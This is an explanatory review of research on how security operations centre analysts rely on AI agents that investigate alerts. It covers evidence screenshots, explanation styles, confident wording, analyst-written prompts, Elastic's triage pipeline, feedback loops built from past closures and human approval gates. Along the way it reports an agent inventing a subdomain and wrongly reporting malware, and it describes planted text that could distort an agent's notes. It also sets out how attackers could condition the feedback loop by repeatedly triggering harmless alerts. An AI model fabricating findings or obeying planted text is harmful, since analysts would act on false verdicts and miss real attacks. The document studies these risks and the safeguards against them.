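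Attempts to make analysts more careful with AI can lead them to reject sound suggestions more often. *ContextBuddy* (2025), which describes an AI assistant for investigating alerts, warns that delaying an AI's recommendation can reduce over-reliance but may cause under-reliance, particularly among experienced analysts who already distrust AI. A SOC that introduces such a delay should therefore measure how often analysts reject correct verdicts as well as how often they accept wrong ones.

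## What helps an analyst check an agent's claims?

An analyst who doubts a draft needs a quick way to check it. Banstola and colleagues define verifiability as whether analysts can confirm information for themselves without redoing the work. Designers have tried to improve it by showing analysts the original records, adding explanations, and changing when the verdict appears.

### Explanations and evidence

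Suppose a draft on the tunnel alert states that a reputation service has no reports against the outside address. The sentence would read the same if the agent's model had made it up. To confirm it, the analyst has to open the service and look up the address, which is the work the agent was meant to save. If the draft also includes a screenshot of the service's page, the analyst can read the result in a few seconds.

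The sentence is part of the model's explanation of what it found and why it reached its verdict, while the picture is evidence because its content comes from the source system. In the university SOC study, the model could choose which address to look up, but it could not alter the picture because separate software captured the pages and the model could produce only text. An agent that could create or edit images would need another safeguard.

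Some claims are much easier to confirm than others, as the tunnel alert shows.

| Claim in the draft | What the analyst can check quickly | What the analyst still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The outside address has no reports against it | The service's page | Whether a clean record means much |
| A student's laptop opened the tunnel | The log and lease records, with matching times | Whether the student or an intruder was using it |
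| No other machine contacted the address | The query and its empty result | Whether the query covered the right systems and dates |
| The activity is harmless | Nothing | The whole case |

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes verifiability as a spectrum and uses a maze to show that it can be one-sided. If an AI says that a maze has a way out and draws the path, a person can quickly check the claim by following it. If the path runs through a wall, the person knows that the explanation is wrong, but not whether the maze has a way out.

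Similarly, a few log records can be enough to confirm an attack, but no single record can confirm that nothing happened. Benign verdicts are therefore the hardest to verify, and they were the only kind that the university's analysts never changed. For these verdicts, a list of the agent's searches, including those that failed or returned nothing, would probably help an analyst more than a picture of one result.

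*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI only when checking its answer took less effort than doing the task unaided.

### The screenshots at the university

The first version of the university's agent reported its search results as text. The text was correct, but analysts would not accept it, and one insisted on repeating the queries by hand. The analysts said they always attached screenshots to their own reports to show that the results came from a trusted source.

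The researchers then added software that opens the web page behind each of the agent's lookups and attaches a screenshot to the draft. The first ticket with these screenshots dates from 28 May 2026, about four weeks after analysts gained access to the agent.

| | Before screenshots | After screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 3 | 105 |
| Median draft reuse | 50.0% | 96.7% |
| Mean draft reuse | 66.0% | 86.1% |
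| Tickets with at least 95% reuse | 1 | 58 |

The large rise in the median depends on three tickets. The published averages imply that one of those drafts scored at least 98% and the other two about 50%, a typical score for a report written from scratch. If one more of the analysts' three reports had followed its draft closely, the "before" median would have been nearly as high as the "after" median. Banstola and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive.

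The change in analysts' use of the agent is stronger evidence. The agent handled 1.4% of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks and 47.9% in the last four, with a peak of 65.4% in one week. The researchers, who were working in the SOC, also noticed that analysts became much more willing to use the agent after the screenshots appeared.

Even so, the study does not establish that the screenshots caused the increase, because it had no comparison group. Analysts may have needed a few weeks to get used to a new tool. Use also rose further after the researchers introduced a new report layout in mid-July, and some analysts wrote their own instructions for the agent. The weekly figures also depended on which analysts were on shift.

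If the screenshots did cause the increase, convenience may have mattered as much as trust. Analysts needed screenshots for their reports, and if the agent hadn't provided them, even an analyst who fully trusted its text would have had to reopen each page and capture it. After the change, analysts reused all of the agent's screenshots on 78 of the 105 tickets, which shows that the screenshots were useful in the reports but not that anyone examined them.

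Ndichu and colleagues cite recent research that found the value of explanations depends more on how well they fit analysts' existing workflow than on separate explanation tools. The screenshots fit that workflow very well because analysts already used them as proof.

Whether the analysts valued the screenshots for proof or for convenience matters a great deal for catching errors, though it may not matter to a SOC that only wants its analysts to use an agent. The study did not measure how well analysts caught errors. A SOC could test whether screenshots help by planting the same false claims in drafts with and without them and comparing how many its analysts catch.

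### Genuine records can still mislead

Screenshots would help an analyst notice some errors more than others. For example, the university's agent invented a subdomain that no search result supported, so an analyst who expected a screenshot for every finding might have noticed that this one had none.

The agent's mistaken report of malware on a Windows computer would be harder to catch. The agent had looked up the malware sample, and a screenshot of that lookup could make the false claim more convincing because it would show a real page about real malware. To catch the error, the analyst would have to check whether anything on the page referred to the computer under investigation.

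The source itself can also be wrong. Liu and Gao had AI models check code for security flaws using notes from an analysis tool, some of which had been made false. The models detected up to 19 percentage points fewer real flaws when a note wrongly stated that the code contained a safety check. When a note wrongly stated that a check was missing, accuracy never fell significantly, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

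Instructions in the prompt did not reliably make the models more sceptical. A better method was to have the model verify each note against the code in a separate step, then show it which notes had failed. This raised accuracy by 12 points for one model when the notes gave false assurances. The gain for a second model was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

The experiment tested models rather than analysts, but investigation agents also depend on what their tools report. A clean result from a reputation service could mislead the agent first and then the analyst who reads its draft. In the phishing triage trial, too, the agent's false reassurance was what clearly misled people.

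### Do explanations prevent over-reliance?

In theory, a written explanation helps people notice when an AI is wrong, but only if they read it and can tell a good explanation from a bad one.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found problems with both. They asked 283 people online to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's suggestion, then gave a final answer. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw the same information presented through highlighting, in a bar chart or as text.

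The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the participants who saw that explanation did not follow it. This probably exaggerates how little people read, since the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. Participants generally spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them. An analyst who already thinks an alert is harmless may therefore skim a draft that calls it benign, which is when they are most likely to miss an attack.

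Paying attention to an explanation could also lead people to the wrong answer. Text explanations held participants' attention the longest and changed the most minds. Among people with no AI experience, text persuaded 76.7% to correct a wrong answer, but also persuaded 73.3% to abandon a right one. Apparently, these participants were swayed by being given reasons, whether or not the reasons were good. Among participants with AI experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%.

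*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, by Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), reports a similar problem in a security task. In the study, 57 people with some knowledge of AI reviewed 20 alerts about possible attacks on drones. A conventional machine-learning system had judged each alert, and six of its verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdicts. A second could also explore charts of the data behind them, and a third could ask a chat assistant based on Llama 3.1 about the same data.

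| | Verdict only | Charts | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched from a wrong answer when the AI was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

The explanations improved accuracy, but the two groups that received them did little better than the 70% they would have scored by copying every one of the system's verdicts. They seem to have gained mainly by following a system that was usually right, and they became much worse at rejecting its verdicts when it was wrong.

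Participants in the chat group rated their assistant slightly more useful than the charts, although they were no more accurate. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made it easier to accept a verdict without inspecting the data. The significance tests compared all three groups at once, so they do not show that chat was worse than charts.

In an earlier experiment, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) asked 300 members of the public to predict reoffending or income (*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*). An AI's prediction improved accuracy on the income task, but adding an explanation made no significant difference on either task.

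People may benefit more from links to sources than from explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with prepared answers from a fictional language model. Some answers were wrong, and the researchers varied whether each came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones, though they increased acceptance of right answers less than explanations did.

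Source links help only if people open them, and Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people rarely did. With a screenshot, the analyst sees the source without having to click.

Participants did accept fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. The university agent's draft in the malware case also contradicted itself. A system that removes contradictions from its drafts could therefore take away one of the reader's best clues that an answer is wrong.

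None of these experiments tested working SOC analysts on their own alerts, and analysts might read an explanation more carefully when they have to sign the report. But it would be unsafe to assume that a persuasive explanation makes an agent's errors easier to catch.

### Comparing explanation styles

The type of explanation may also matter. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation in a study of 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students who had studied IT security. Each participant sorted 16 simulated alerts, four with each style, into real threats, benign anomalies and false positives. Every alert came with an AI recommendation. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products.

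The first style showed the AI's confidence as a bar. The second gave a rationale of two or three sentences. The third, called a counterfactual, described what would have changed the AI's recommendation. For example, the alert would have had a lower priority if the source address had not been on a list of known threats. The fourth, a hybrid, showed the confidence bar and let participants open a rationale.

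| | Confidence | Rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Perceived workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Changed first answer | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Participants were more accurate with the hybrid and counterfactual styles than with the other two. The four-point difference between hybrid and counterfactual could easily be due to chance. Counterfactuals took the longest and felt like the most work. Participants worked fastest with written rationales, but some of the less experienced ones accepted the rationales uncritically.

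These results suggest that people make better decisions when they can explore an explanation instead of just reading it. But every condition included an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether any of them was better than no explanation. Rajhans also did not report accuracy separately for right and wrong recommendations. Participants might have done better with the hybrid because they caught more of the AI's errors, or because they followed more of its good advice.

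The study measured "trust calibration" with a questionnaire about how much participants trusted the system. The hybrid scored highest, but a high score could mean that people trusted it too much. The tasks were also much quicker than real investigations. Participants spent about 20 seconds on each alert, while the commercial SOC in Eindhoven estimated ten minutes for its procedure.

### Evidence without a recommendation

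An assistant could also present evidence and leave the verdict to the analyst, an approach sometimes called evaluative AI. *ContextBuddy*, by Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, describes a system that does this. For each alert, the system selects the types of network data that seem most relevant and shows how each piece counts for or against every possible kind of attack, without recommending an answer.

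The researchers tested the system on 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Each participant classified four alerts in each of three conditions.

| Condition | Correct answers | Average time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| All of the data | 65.4% | 187 seconds |
| Only the data ContextBuddy selected | 86.5% | 142 seconds |
| ContextBuddy's selection, with the option to add more | 65.4% | 183 seconds |

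Participants got 45 of 52 answers right when they saw only the selected data, compared with 34 of 52 when they saw all of it. They also worked about a quarter faster with the selected data. The largest improvement came on harmless events that a model tended to mistake for attacks. Seven of the 13 participants classified these correctly with the selected data, and none did with all of the data.

The gain disappeared when participants could add more data. They felt as though they were using two versions of the assistant, and on the harder alerts the two versions suggested different answers. This condition always came last, so tiredness may also have contributed.

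No group received a recommendation, so the results do not show that giving evidence for and against each answer works better than recommending one. The main difference between the first two conditions was how much data participants saw. ContextBuddy may have helped by removing distractions. That would be useful to a beginner but could hide something an expert would want to see.

An assistant can also influence people without stating a verdict. If most of the evidence it shows points to one kind of attack, participants can easily guess its verdict. The evidence came from SHAP, a method that estimates how much each piece of data affected a model's prediction. SHAP explains the model's behaviour but does not independently confirm what happened on the network. *In Search of Verifiability* argues that such explanations rarely let people confirm that an answer is right.

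### The effect of confident wording

A draft's tone can influence an analyst even when its evidence does not change. Tariq, Singh and colleagues at CSIRO studied this in *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) as part of a broader test of language models as security assistants. They recruited 34 people to identify phishing emails and 24 to identify network intrusions, with a few people doing both. No one in the intrusion study was a professional analyst.

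Participants judged half the cases alone and half with an assistant they could question. The phishing assistant used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and the intrusion assistant used GPT-4. Both models are several generations old. Each person saw only six emails or four samples of network traffic.

The researchers measured precision (the share of cases participants called attacks that were attacks) and recall (the share of real attacks participants caught).

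| Task | Who judged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | People alone | 73% | 91% |
| | AI alone | 60% | 100% |
| | People with AI | 77% | 94% |
| Intrusion | People alone | 73% | 59% |
| | AI alone | 100% | 50% |
| | People with AI | 78% | 75% |

People did better with the assistant on both tasks. The largest gain was in intrusion detection, where people working with GPT-4 caught more attacks than people alone or GPT-4 alone. This suggests that GPT-4 helped people interpret unfamiliar data even when it did not identify the attack. Most participants in that study asked it to analyse the data, and only one asked just for a verdict.

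In the phishing task, the assistant gave a definite answer about half the time and hedged otherwise. Participants were significantly more likely to follow definite answers than hedged ones (p = 0.026). The published coefficient implies that the odds of following a definite answer were almost five times as high.

Tariq and colleagues conclude that people accept confident answers even when the answers are wrong. That is plausible, but only 9% of the phishing assistant's responses were wrong, so the researchers had few chances to observe it. They also counted how often participants changed their minds when they disagreed with the assistant.

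| What happened | Phishing | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one | 14 | 14 |
| Switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one | 3 | 5 |
| Kept a wrong answer although the AI was right | 8 | 6 |

Across both tasks, the assistant's advice led participants to correct 28 wrong answers and to change eight right answers to wrong ones. Participants also ignored correct advice 14 times, often because the assistant had sounded unsure. An agent that hedges everything may therefore make analysts less likely to accept bad advice but more likely to reject good advice. Ideally, its wording would reflect the strength of the evidence.

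Agents often misjudge how likely they are to be right. In the AIDA example described earlier, one component was 95% confident that an ordinary mail program was an attacker. In Rajhans's experiment, confidence bars alone gave the lowest accuracy, and 42% of participants said they glanced at the bars but rarely looked at the details. A draft could instead state what is missing, for example that the agent could not identify the device's owner, because an analyst can act on that but can do little with a 70% confidence score.

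The assistant may also have helped people learn. The researchers varied the order of the phishing task, and participants who began with the assistant did better when they later worked alone. But scores rose during the session in both orders, so some of this improvement probably came from practice. The intrusion task had a fixed order, so it cannot show whether the assistant had a lasting effect.

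### Deciding before seeing the verdict

Asking analysts to record their own judgement before they see the agent's verdict keeps the verdict from swaying that judgement. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people stop and think before they accept a suggestion. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. For example, a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one.

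*AI Watchdog* reports that such designs reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least for single decisions. Spillner and colleagues describe three earlier experiments that also support deciding first. Green and Chen found that deciding first improved the joint performance of people and AI. Fogliato and colleagues found that people reading medical images agreed with an AI less often when they decided first. Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants liked those designs less.

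However, *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people who assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence. The designs were particularly ineffective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

In the drone experiment, all participants gave a first answer before any of them used the chat assistant. When the AI was wrong, those who used the assistant kept a correct first answer only 11% of the time. Recording a first judgement therefore does not stop a persuasive explanation from changing it afterwards.

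Deciding first may also make people too attached to their own answers. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, participants who spent longer on their first answer were less likely to change it. When that answer was wrong and the AI was right, they kept it about half the time. The analysis did not include people who saw the AI's suggestion immediately, so it cannot show how much of this under-reliance came from deciding first. An analyst who has spent ten minutes developing an innocent explanation for an alert may be reluctant to accept an agent's evidence of an attack.

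An analyst who needs ten minutes to investigate an alert unaided would need almost 17 hours to reach independent verdicts on 100 alerts. The agent would then save the analyst little work except the writing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* warns that too much friction can also reduce performance and trust.

A faster version would show analysts the records the agent retrieved, and reveal its explanation and verdict only after they had recorded their own. Analysts would save the time spent on searches but still have to interpret the results. This would not help them find evidence the agent never looked for. None of these experiments tested this arrangement with working SOC analysts.

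A SOC could also require independent verdicts on only a sample of tickets. Judging one in ten of those 100 alerts independently would take less than two hours. The sample should include alerts that the agent called benign, because those verdicts are the hardest to verify. The recorded answers would also show how often analysts changed their minds after seeing the agent's verdict.

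## What happens when analysts can change how the agent works?

An analyst who keeps correcting the same fault in an agent's drafts may prefer to change the agent. The quickest way is to send it a message during an investigation. The analyst can also rerun the ticket with different instructions. For a lasting change, the analyst can edit what the model reads before every investigation, including the prompt (the agent's standing instructions) and the context (other material, such as past cases).

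| Way of steering | Example on the tunnel alert | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Ask the agent to search a longer period | This ticket |
| Rerun | Start again with instructions to identify the device first | This ticket |
| Lasting change | Add to the prompt that students often open tunnels | Every later ticket that uses the prompt |

Advice that is harmless in a message to the agent can be dangerous as a standing instruction in its prompt. In the university SOC study, one analyst told the agent that nothing ending in the university's own domain name was malicious. That may have been true for that ticket, but an agent that always followed it would also clear a university web server that an attacker had taken over.

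### Messages and reruns

Analysts rarely corrected the agent in conversation, although Banstola and colleagues had expected them to. They sent a message after the opening request on only 17 of the 108 tickets. Of the 31 codes the researchers applied to these messages, 22 concerned the investigation itself, such as demanding raw evidence (six times), pointing out a missed step (four) or pasting in data the agent could not retrieve (four). Another five were for requests to change the report's format or length, and only one was for dictating the conclusion or the recommended action.

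Analysts discarded the agent's draft on four of the 17 tickets where they had sent it a message (24%), compared with six of the other 91 (7%). The messages may not have made the drafts worse, since analysts had more reason to write to the agent when an investigation was going badly, and some of those drafts may have been beyond repair. The counts are also small. If analysts had kept one of the four discarded drafts, the 24% would have been 18%.

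Analysts reran 14 tickets from the start, nine of them with a different prompt and one with a different model. They discarded the text on one of the 14, about the same rate as on other tickets. Rerunning may fix an investigation better than sending a message does, because the model no longer has its earlier reasoning in its context. But analysts chose which remedy to use, and they may have rerun only the tickets that looked fixable.

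### Prompts written by analysts

The university's analysts could also write their own prompts, save several versions and switch between them. A prompt set the order of the searches, the conditions for dropping a line of inquiry and the layout of the report. This suited analysts with different habits, since some look up every outside address before checking the internal logs, while others identify the device first and skip the reputation checks if the traffic is a routine software update. The embedded researchers helped analysts learn to write prompts, so analysts in a SOC without that help might write fewer.

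The researchers compared draft reuse (how closely the filed report matched the draft) under three kinds of prompt. One was the revised default, which the researchers wrote in July after analysts described what they wanted to read.

| Prompt | Tickets | Median draft reuse | Mean draft reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original default | 38 | 69.8% | 76.1% |
| Revised default | 15 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Written by an analyst | 55 | 98.2% | 91.1% |

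Banstola and colleagues conclude that analysts became more comfortable trusting the agent as they shaped its behaviour. This may be true, but the comparison cannot establish it, because analysts chose their own prompts. Analysts who write their own prompts probably already like the agent. Three people supplied most of the tickets, so one enthusiast's habits could account for much of the gap. Analysts may also have used their own prompts for the kinds of alert that the agent handled best.

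Changes over time cause a similar problem. Analysts needed some experience with the agent before they could write a useful prompt, so their prompts probably ran more often in the later months. By then the researchers had improved the agent in other ways, and the analysts had gained more practice with it.

The revised default changed only the report's layout, not the agent's workflow or tools, yet its median reuse was close to that of the analysts' own prompts. Much of the gap may therefore come from format. If an agent writes a report the way an analyst would, the analyst has less to edit, whether or not the verdict is right. Banstola and colleagues do not report how often analysts kept the verdict under each kind of prompt, which would have been a better sign of trust in the agent's judgement.

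A personal prompt can also cause the agent to miss evidence. If an analyst tells the agent to stop searching once an outside address has a clean reputation, the agent will skip the internal logs on every such ticket. The analyst thinks those searches are unnecessary and is unlikely to notice their absence, so draft reuse would stay high. A SOC could guard against this by testing each new prompt on old cases with known answers, including real attacks, before anyone uses it on live alerts.

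### Building tools with SOC staff

Analysts can also steer a tool by working with the people who build it. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes how two doctoral researchers joined a multinational company's SOC for six months in 2025. Because the SOC was fully remote, they watched analysts through video calls and shared screens. They later handled alerts themselves. The 18 participants ranged from analysts to the head of security. Two members of the research team also worked on the university SOC study, so the projects are not independent tests of this approach.

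The researchers and analysts developed three tools. The query builder wrote searches in the log system's query language. The root cause tool turned an incident's logs into a report on what had happened and why. The asset discovery tool looked for machines that had stopped reporting to the company's security system and drafted emails to their owners. All three ran on a small language model inside the company, because analysts could not paste alerts into an outside service. None of them determined whether an alert was malicious.

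The first query builder worked badly. The researchers had supplied it with examples from the security vendor's website and only one from a real investigation. It gave the model the examples most similar to an analyst's request, but queries based on the vendor's examples were poor. The tool also had no place for an alert's details, so the model filled in generic or invented values.

It helped that the researchers added a separate box for log data and that analysts contributed examples from their own work. *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, a workshop paper on the same project by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, explains that these examples were hard to get because analysts were willing to help but had little time to write down what they knew. The work lagged until the SOC director required it. Analysts then used the tool more often. Letting analysts shape the tool therefore also gave them extra work,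 at least at first.

Hahn and colleagues report that analysts treated the tools' output as provisional, often using it only as a starting point even when they accepted it. Analysts considered whether they could inspect a result quickly, whether similar inputs gave consistent results, and whether checking the result took more effort than the tool saved. The researchers instructed the root cause tool to indicate when information was unavailable instead of guessing.

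Some changes were beyond the analysts' control. The asset discovery tool could save much time only if it collected data from other company systems by itself. The researchers' original proposal to the company's AI governance team had not covered this, and later discussions did not lead to approval. Analysts kept using the tool but had to supply the data by hand.

A month after the researchers left, two of the three analysts they asked said the tools were still in use. One reported using them only when needed. This is modest evidence that the tools were useful, and it comes from people who helped design them. The researchers did not measure whether the queries became more accurate or whether analysts made better decisions.

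The query builder also stored what analysts supplied so that colleagues could benefit from it later. One analyst praised this as a way for team members to learn from each other. A shared store can also spread mistakes, which matters more when the store contains verdicts.

### Elastic's pipeline

Elastic sells security software and tests new versions in its own SOC. Musquez (2026), an automation engineer at the company, described the SOC's AI pipeline. In an earlier version of the pipeline, the agents had access only to the current alert and the logs, and their verdicts matched the analysts' about 60% of the time. Analysts stopped reading the agents' long summaries because it was quicker to investigate an alert by hand.

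Elastic kept the same model but gave it more context. The new pipeline works as follows:

1. When a detection rule raises an alert, ordinary software retrieves the investigation guide that Elastic's engineers wrote for that rule.
2. The software looks up the user in Workday, a personnel system. It flags people who joined in the last 90 days, will leave in the next 90, or work in a higher-risk area such as the help desk.
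3. It retrieves cases from the same rule that analysts closed in the last 30 days, including the analysts' reasons and the AI's verdicts.
4. The first agent looks for patterns in this material, such as the share of past cases that were harmless. It has no tools and cannot search for anything else.
5. The second agent follows the investigation guide, searches the logs and gives a verdict with a confidence score.
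6. The third agent condenses the findings into a short summary, which appears in the case record and in Slack, a workplace chat application.
7. An analyst who agrees can press a Slack button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct". This assigns the case to the analyst, fills in the closure notes and closes it.

Analysts influence this pipeline every time they close a case, even if they never edit a prompt. They can also mark a verdict incorrect and explain why, and the agents read that explanation the next time the rule fires.

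This could fix the problem behind many of the university agent's uncertain verdicts. After a few closed tickets, the agent would have learned that students often open Cloudflare tunnels, without anyone adding that to a prompt.

The design has weaknesses too. In its instructions for the summary, Elastic asks for "no hedging", although an analyst may need to know that the evidence is weak. Planted text could also distort the first agent's notes, which the second agent reads. Elastic maintains that planted text cannot override the first agent's behaviour because that agent has no tools, but the lack of tools only limits the damage.

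### What does "92% correct" mean?

Elastic reports that verdict correctness rose from 60% to 92%. It counted a verdict as correct if it matched the reason an analyst chose when closing the case. The figure therefore measures agreement with analysts, and nobody checked separately whether the analysts were right. Elastic also has a commercial interest in the result because it built the pipeline with products it sells.

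The two percentages may not measure the same thing. When the figure was 60%, analysts were ignoring the summaries, so they were mostly reaching their own conclusions. Later they read the summary first and often closed the case straight away. Some of the increase could come from analysts following the agent more often. The one-click button also makes it easier to agree with the agent. Elastic added it after the other changes, though, so it may have had little effect on the published figure.

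The agents had also seen how analysts closed similar cases, which would help them predict the next closure even if the analyst got it wrong. Elastic gives the example of a rule that has fired 50 times with 48 false positives. An agent that answered "false positive" every time would match 96% of those closures and miss both real threats. To know whether its agent is safe, a SOC needs a separate figure for real threats.

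The pipeline is probably much more useful than the version analysts ignored, because the rise is large and extra context should help an agent. But Elastic changed several things at once and had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much the past closures contributed.

### How one wrong closure leads to another

Under Elastic's prompt, the analyst's chosen reason "should be seen as the truth". This works well when the analyst was right, and an invented example shows what can happen when the analyst was wrong.

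Suppose a rule fires when someone installs a remote-access program. In the past month, analysts have correctly closed two cases as IT support and one as an attack. An intruder then installs the program on a laptop in the accounts department. Because IT support uses the same program, the agent suggests "benign", and a busy analyst agrees. A week later, the intruder installs it on a second laptop.

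This time the agent finds a nearly identical case with a note attributing it to IT support, so the agent has more reason to answer "benign" than before. The analyst sees that a colleague apparently reached the same conclusion and closes the second case too.

| Point in time | Cases recorded as benign | Cases that were benign |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intrusion | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| After the first laptop | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
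| After the second laptop | 4 of 5 (80%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

The record looks more reassuring as the intrusion spreads. Under Elastic's measure, both wrong verdicts would also count as correct.

Experiments outside SOCs support part of this chain. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that when an agent retrieves a past case very similar to its current one, it tends to produce a very similar answer, including any mistakes in the old one. The researchers tested three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini, with different rules for what to remember. The table shows how often each agent succeeded.

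| What the agent remembered | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every answer it gave | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Answers that matched the known solution | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The first two agents did worse when they remembered everything than when they learned nothing new, but all three improved when they remembered only verified answers. The agent that identified network attacks improved much less than the others, and with 1,200 test cases its three-point gain could be partly due to chance. Having a language model approve answers barely helped that agent, so a SOC should not assume that a second model can do the checking.

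Deleting a faulty rule may not be enough to correct an agent. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which a faulty rule influences an agent's actions, and the agent later infers the same rule again from the record of those actions, which remains after the rule is deleted. The evidence for the full cycle is only correlational and comes from simulated household tasks, shopping and science experiments.

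The same thing could happen at Elastic. Its 30-day limit would eventually remove the first laptop's case, but by then newer cases might repeat the error. The first agent reads the AI's old summaries as well as analysts' comments, so a mistaken explanation can return even if no analyst wrote it.

Wang and colleagues suggest keeping records of what happened and discarding the lessons an agent draws from them, so that the agent has to work out the lessons again each time. In seven of their nine comparisons, agents that stored raw records did better than agents that stored inferred rules. For a SOC, this would mean keeping the logs and final outcome of each case but leaving the agent's old summaries out of its context.

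### Rewriting the agent's instructions from closures

Some systems use analysts' past decisions to rewrite the prompt itself. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) tested this on four types of alert from a large company's SOC. For each type, a language model read 100 past alerts with the analysts' decisions, wrote instructions for triage and revised them repeatedly. The system accepted a final version only if it escalated every alert that analysts had escalated. If no version passed, people would continue to handle that type of alert.

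The researchers then tried the instructions on 150 later alerts of each type. For three of the four types, the agent still escalated every alert that analysts had escalated, although one of these results is weak evidence because only five of the 150 alerts needed escalation. For the fourth type, suspicious programs running on computers, the agent caught only 81% of the alerts that analysts had escalated, missing about 12 of 60, even though the instructions had fitted past alerts perfectly.

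These results measure agreement with analysts too. If the analysts had wrongly dismissed an attack, the system would have treated that dismissal as correct and taught the agent to repeat it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the labels reflect one company's priorities and tolerance for risk. They also argue against keeping old cases indefinitely, because the right decision can change. For example, an alert about a dangerous address may no longer need attention once the firewall blocks that address.

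As a safeguard, their design would have the SOC check a sample of the alerts that the agent closed after deployment, and a single missed threat would trigger a rewrite based on recent cases. That rewrite would be safer if someone first corrected any wrong closures among those cases.

### Independent checks

Attackers could exploit this kind of feedback, for example by triggering the same alert many times with harmless activity, waiting for analysts to close those cases, and then using the same method in a real attack. Ndichu and colleagues found that research still lacks an auditable way to feed closures back into alert screening without creating blind spots that attackers control.

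Independent checks would interrupt the cycle. In the laptop example, a second analyst could investigate the first case from the logs, without seeing the agent's verdict or the original closure. They might ask IT support and learn that nobody there had done the installation. The SOC would then change the record to "malicious", and the agent would find a confirmed attack when the second laptop triggered an alert. If the SOC had already closed the second case, it would also need to reopen that case and any others that relied on the first.

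Checking a random tenth of closures would give a 10% chance of catching any particular mistake. If the same mistake appeared in five cases, the chance of catching at least one would rise to 41%, but the intruder would have had more time. It might be better to use the same effort to check a closed case when the agent first relies on it to call something benign. Until then, the agent could treat the closure as one analyst's opinion.

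This matters more if agents start to close cases without an analyst. Musquez has also written about Elastic's decision to let AI close 12% of cases on its own. If an agent later treats those closures as correct, it will learn from verdicts that no person reviewed.

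## Where should a person have to approve?

An approval gate is a point where an agent cannot proceed until a person agrees. For the tunnel alert, a SOC could require approval for each log query, for the verdict, for closing the ticket, or for blocking the tunnel. Each gate gives a person a chance to catch an error, but it also takes up that person's time and makes the agent wait.

An approval gate can let the agent take some actions without stopping. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes three common patterns. The agent can pause before every action that might matter, act first and show a person the result, or work without pausing until it meets a sign of risk, such as sensitive data or low confidence.

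### Queries, verdicts, closures and actions

| What needs approval | What the agent does while waiting | What an error costs | Can the SOC undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A query | Stops, because the next query depends on the result | A wasted investigation | Yes, unless the query sent data outside |
| The verdict | Can start on another alert | Nothing until someone acts on it | Yes, easily |
| Closing the ticket | Can start on another alert | A real attacker may stay free | It can reopen the ticket but not recover the lost time |
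| Disabling an account | Holds back while any attacker carries on | An employee cannot work | Yes, apart from the working time lost |

Approving every query is rarely worth the effort. The university's agent could only read records, so a run that goes wrong wastes an investigation but changes nothing on the network, as Banstola and colleagues point out. If the agent made five queries on each of 100 alerts, analysts would have to approve 500 queries and follow each investigation closely enough to know whether a query made sense.

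Queries that send data outside the organisation are an exception. If an agent uploads a confidential document to a public scanning service, nobody can take it back. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a possible solution from coding tools such as OpenAI's Codex, in which the agent works freely inside a restricted area and asks the user only before leaving it. A SOC could define the restricted area as its own systems.

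One approval often covers both the verdict and the closure of a ticket, as with Elastic's one-click button, but errors in the two have different consequences. A colleague can still question a wrong verdict while the ticket is open, but people stop looking at the ticket once it closes.

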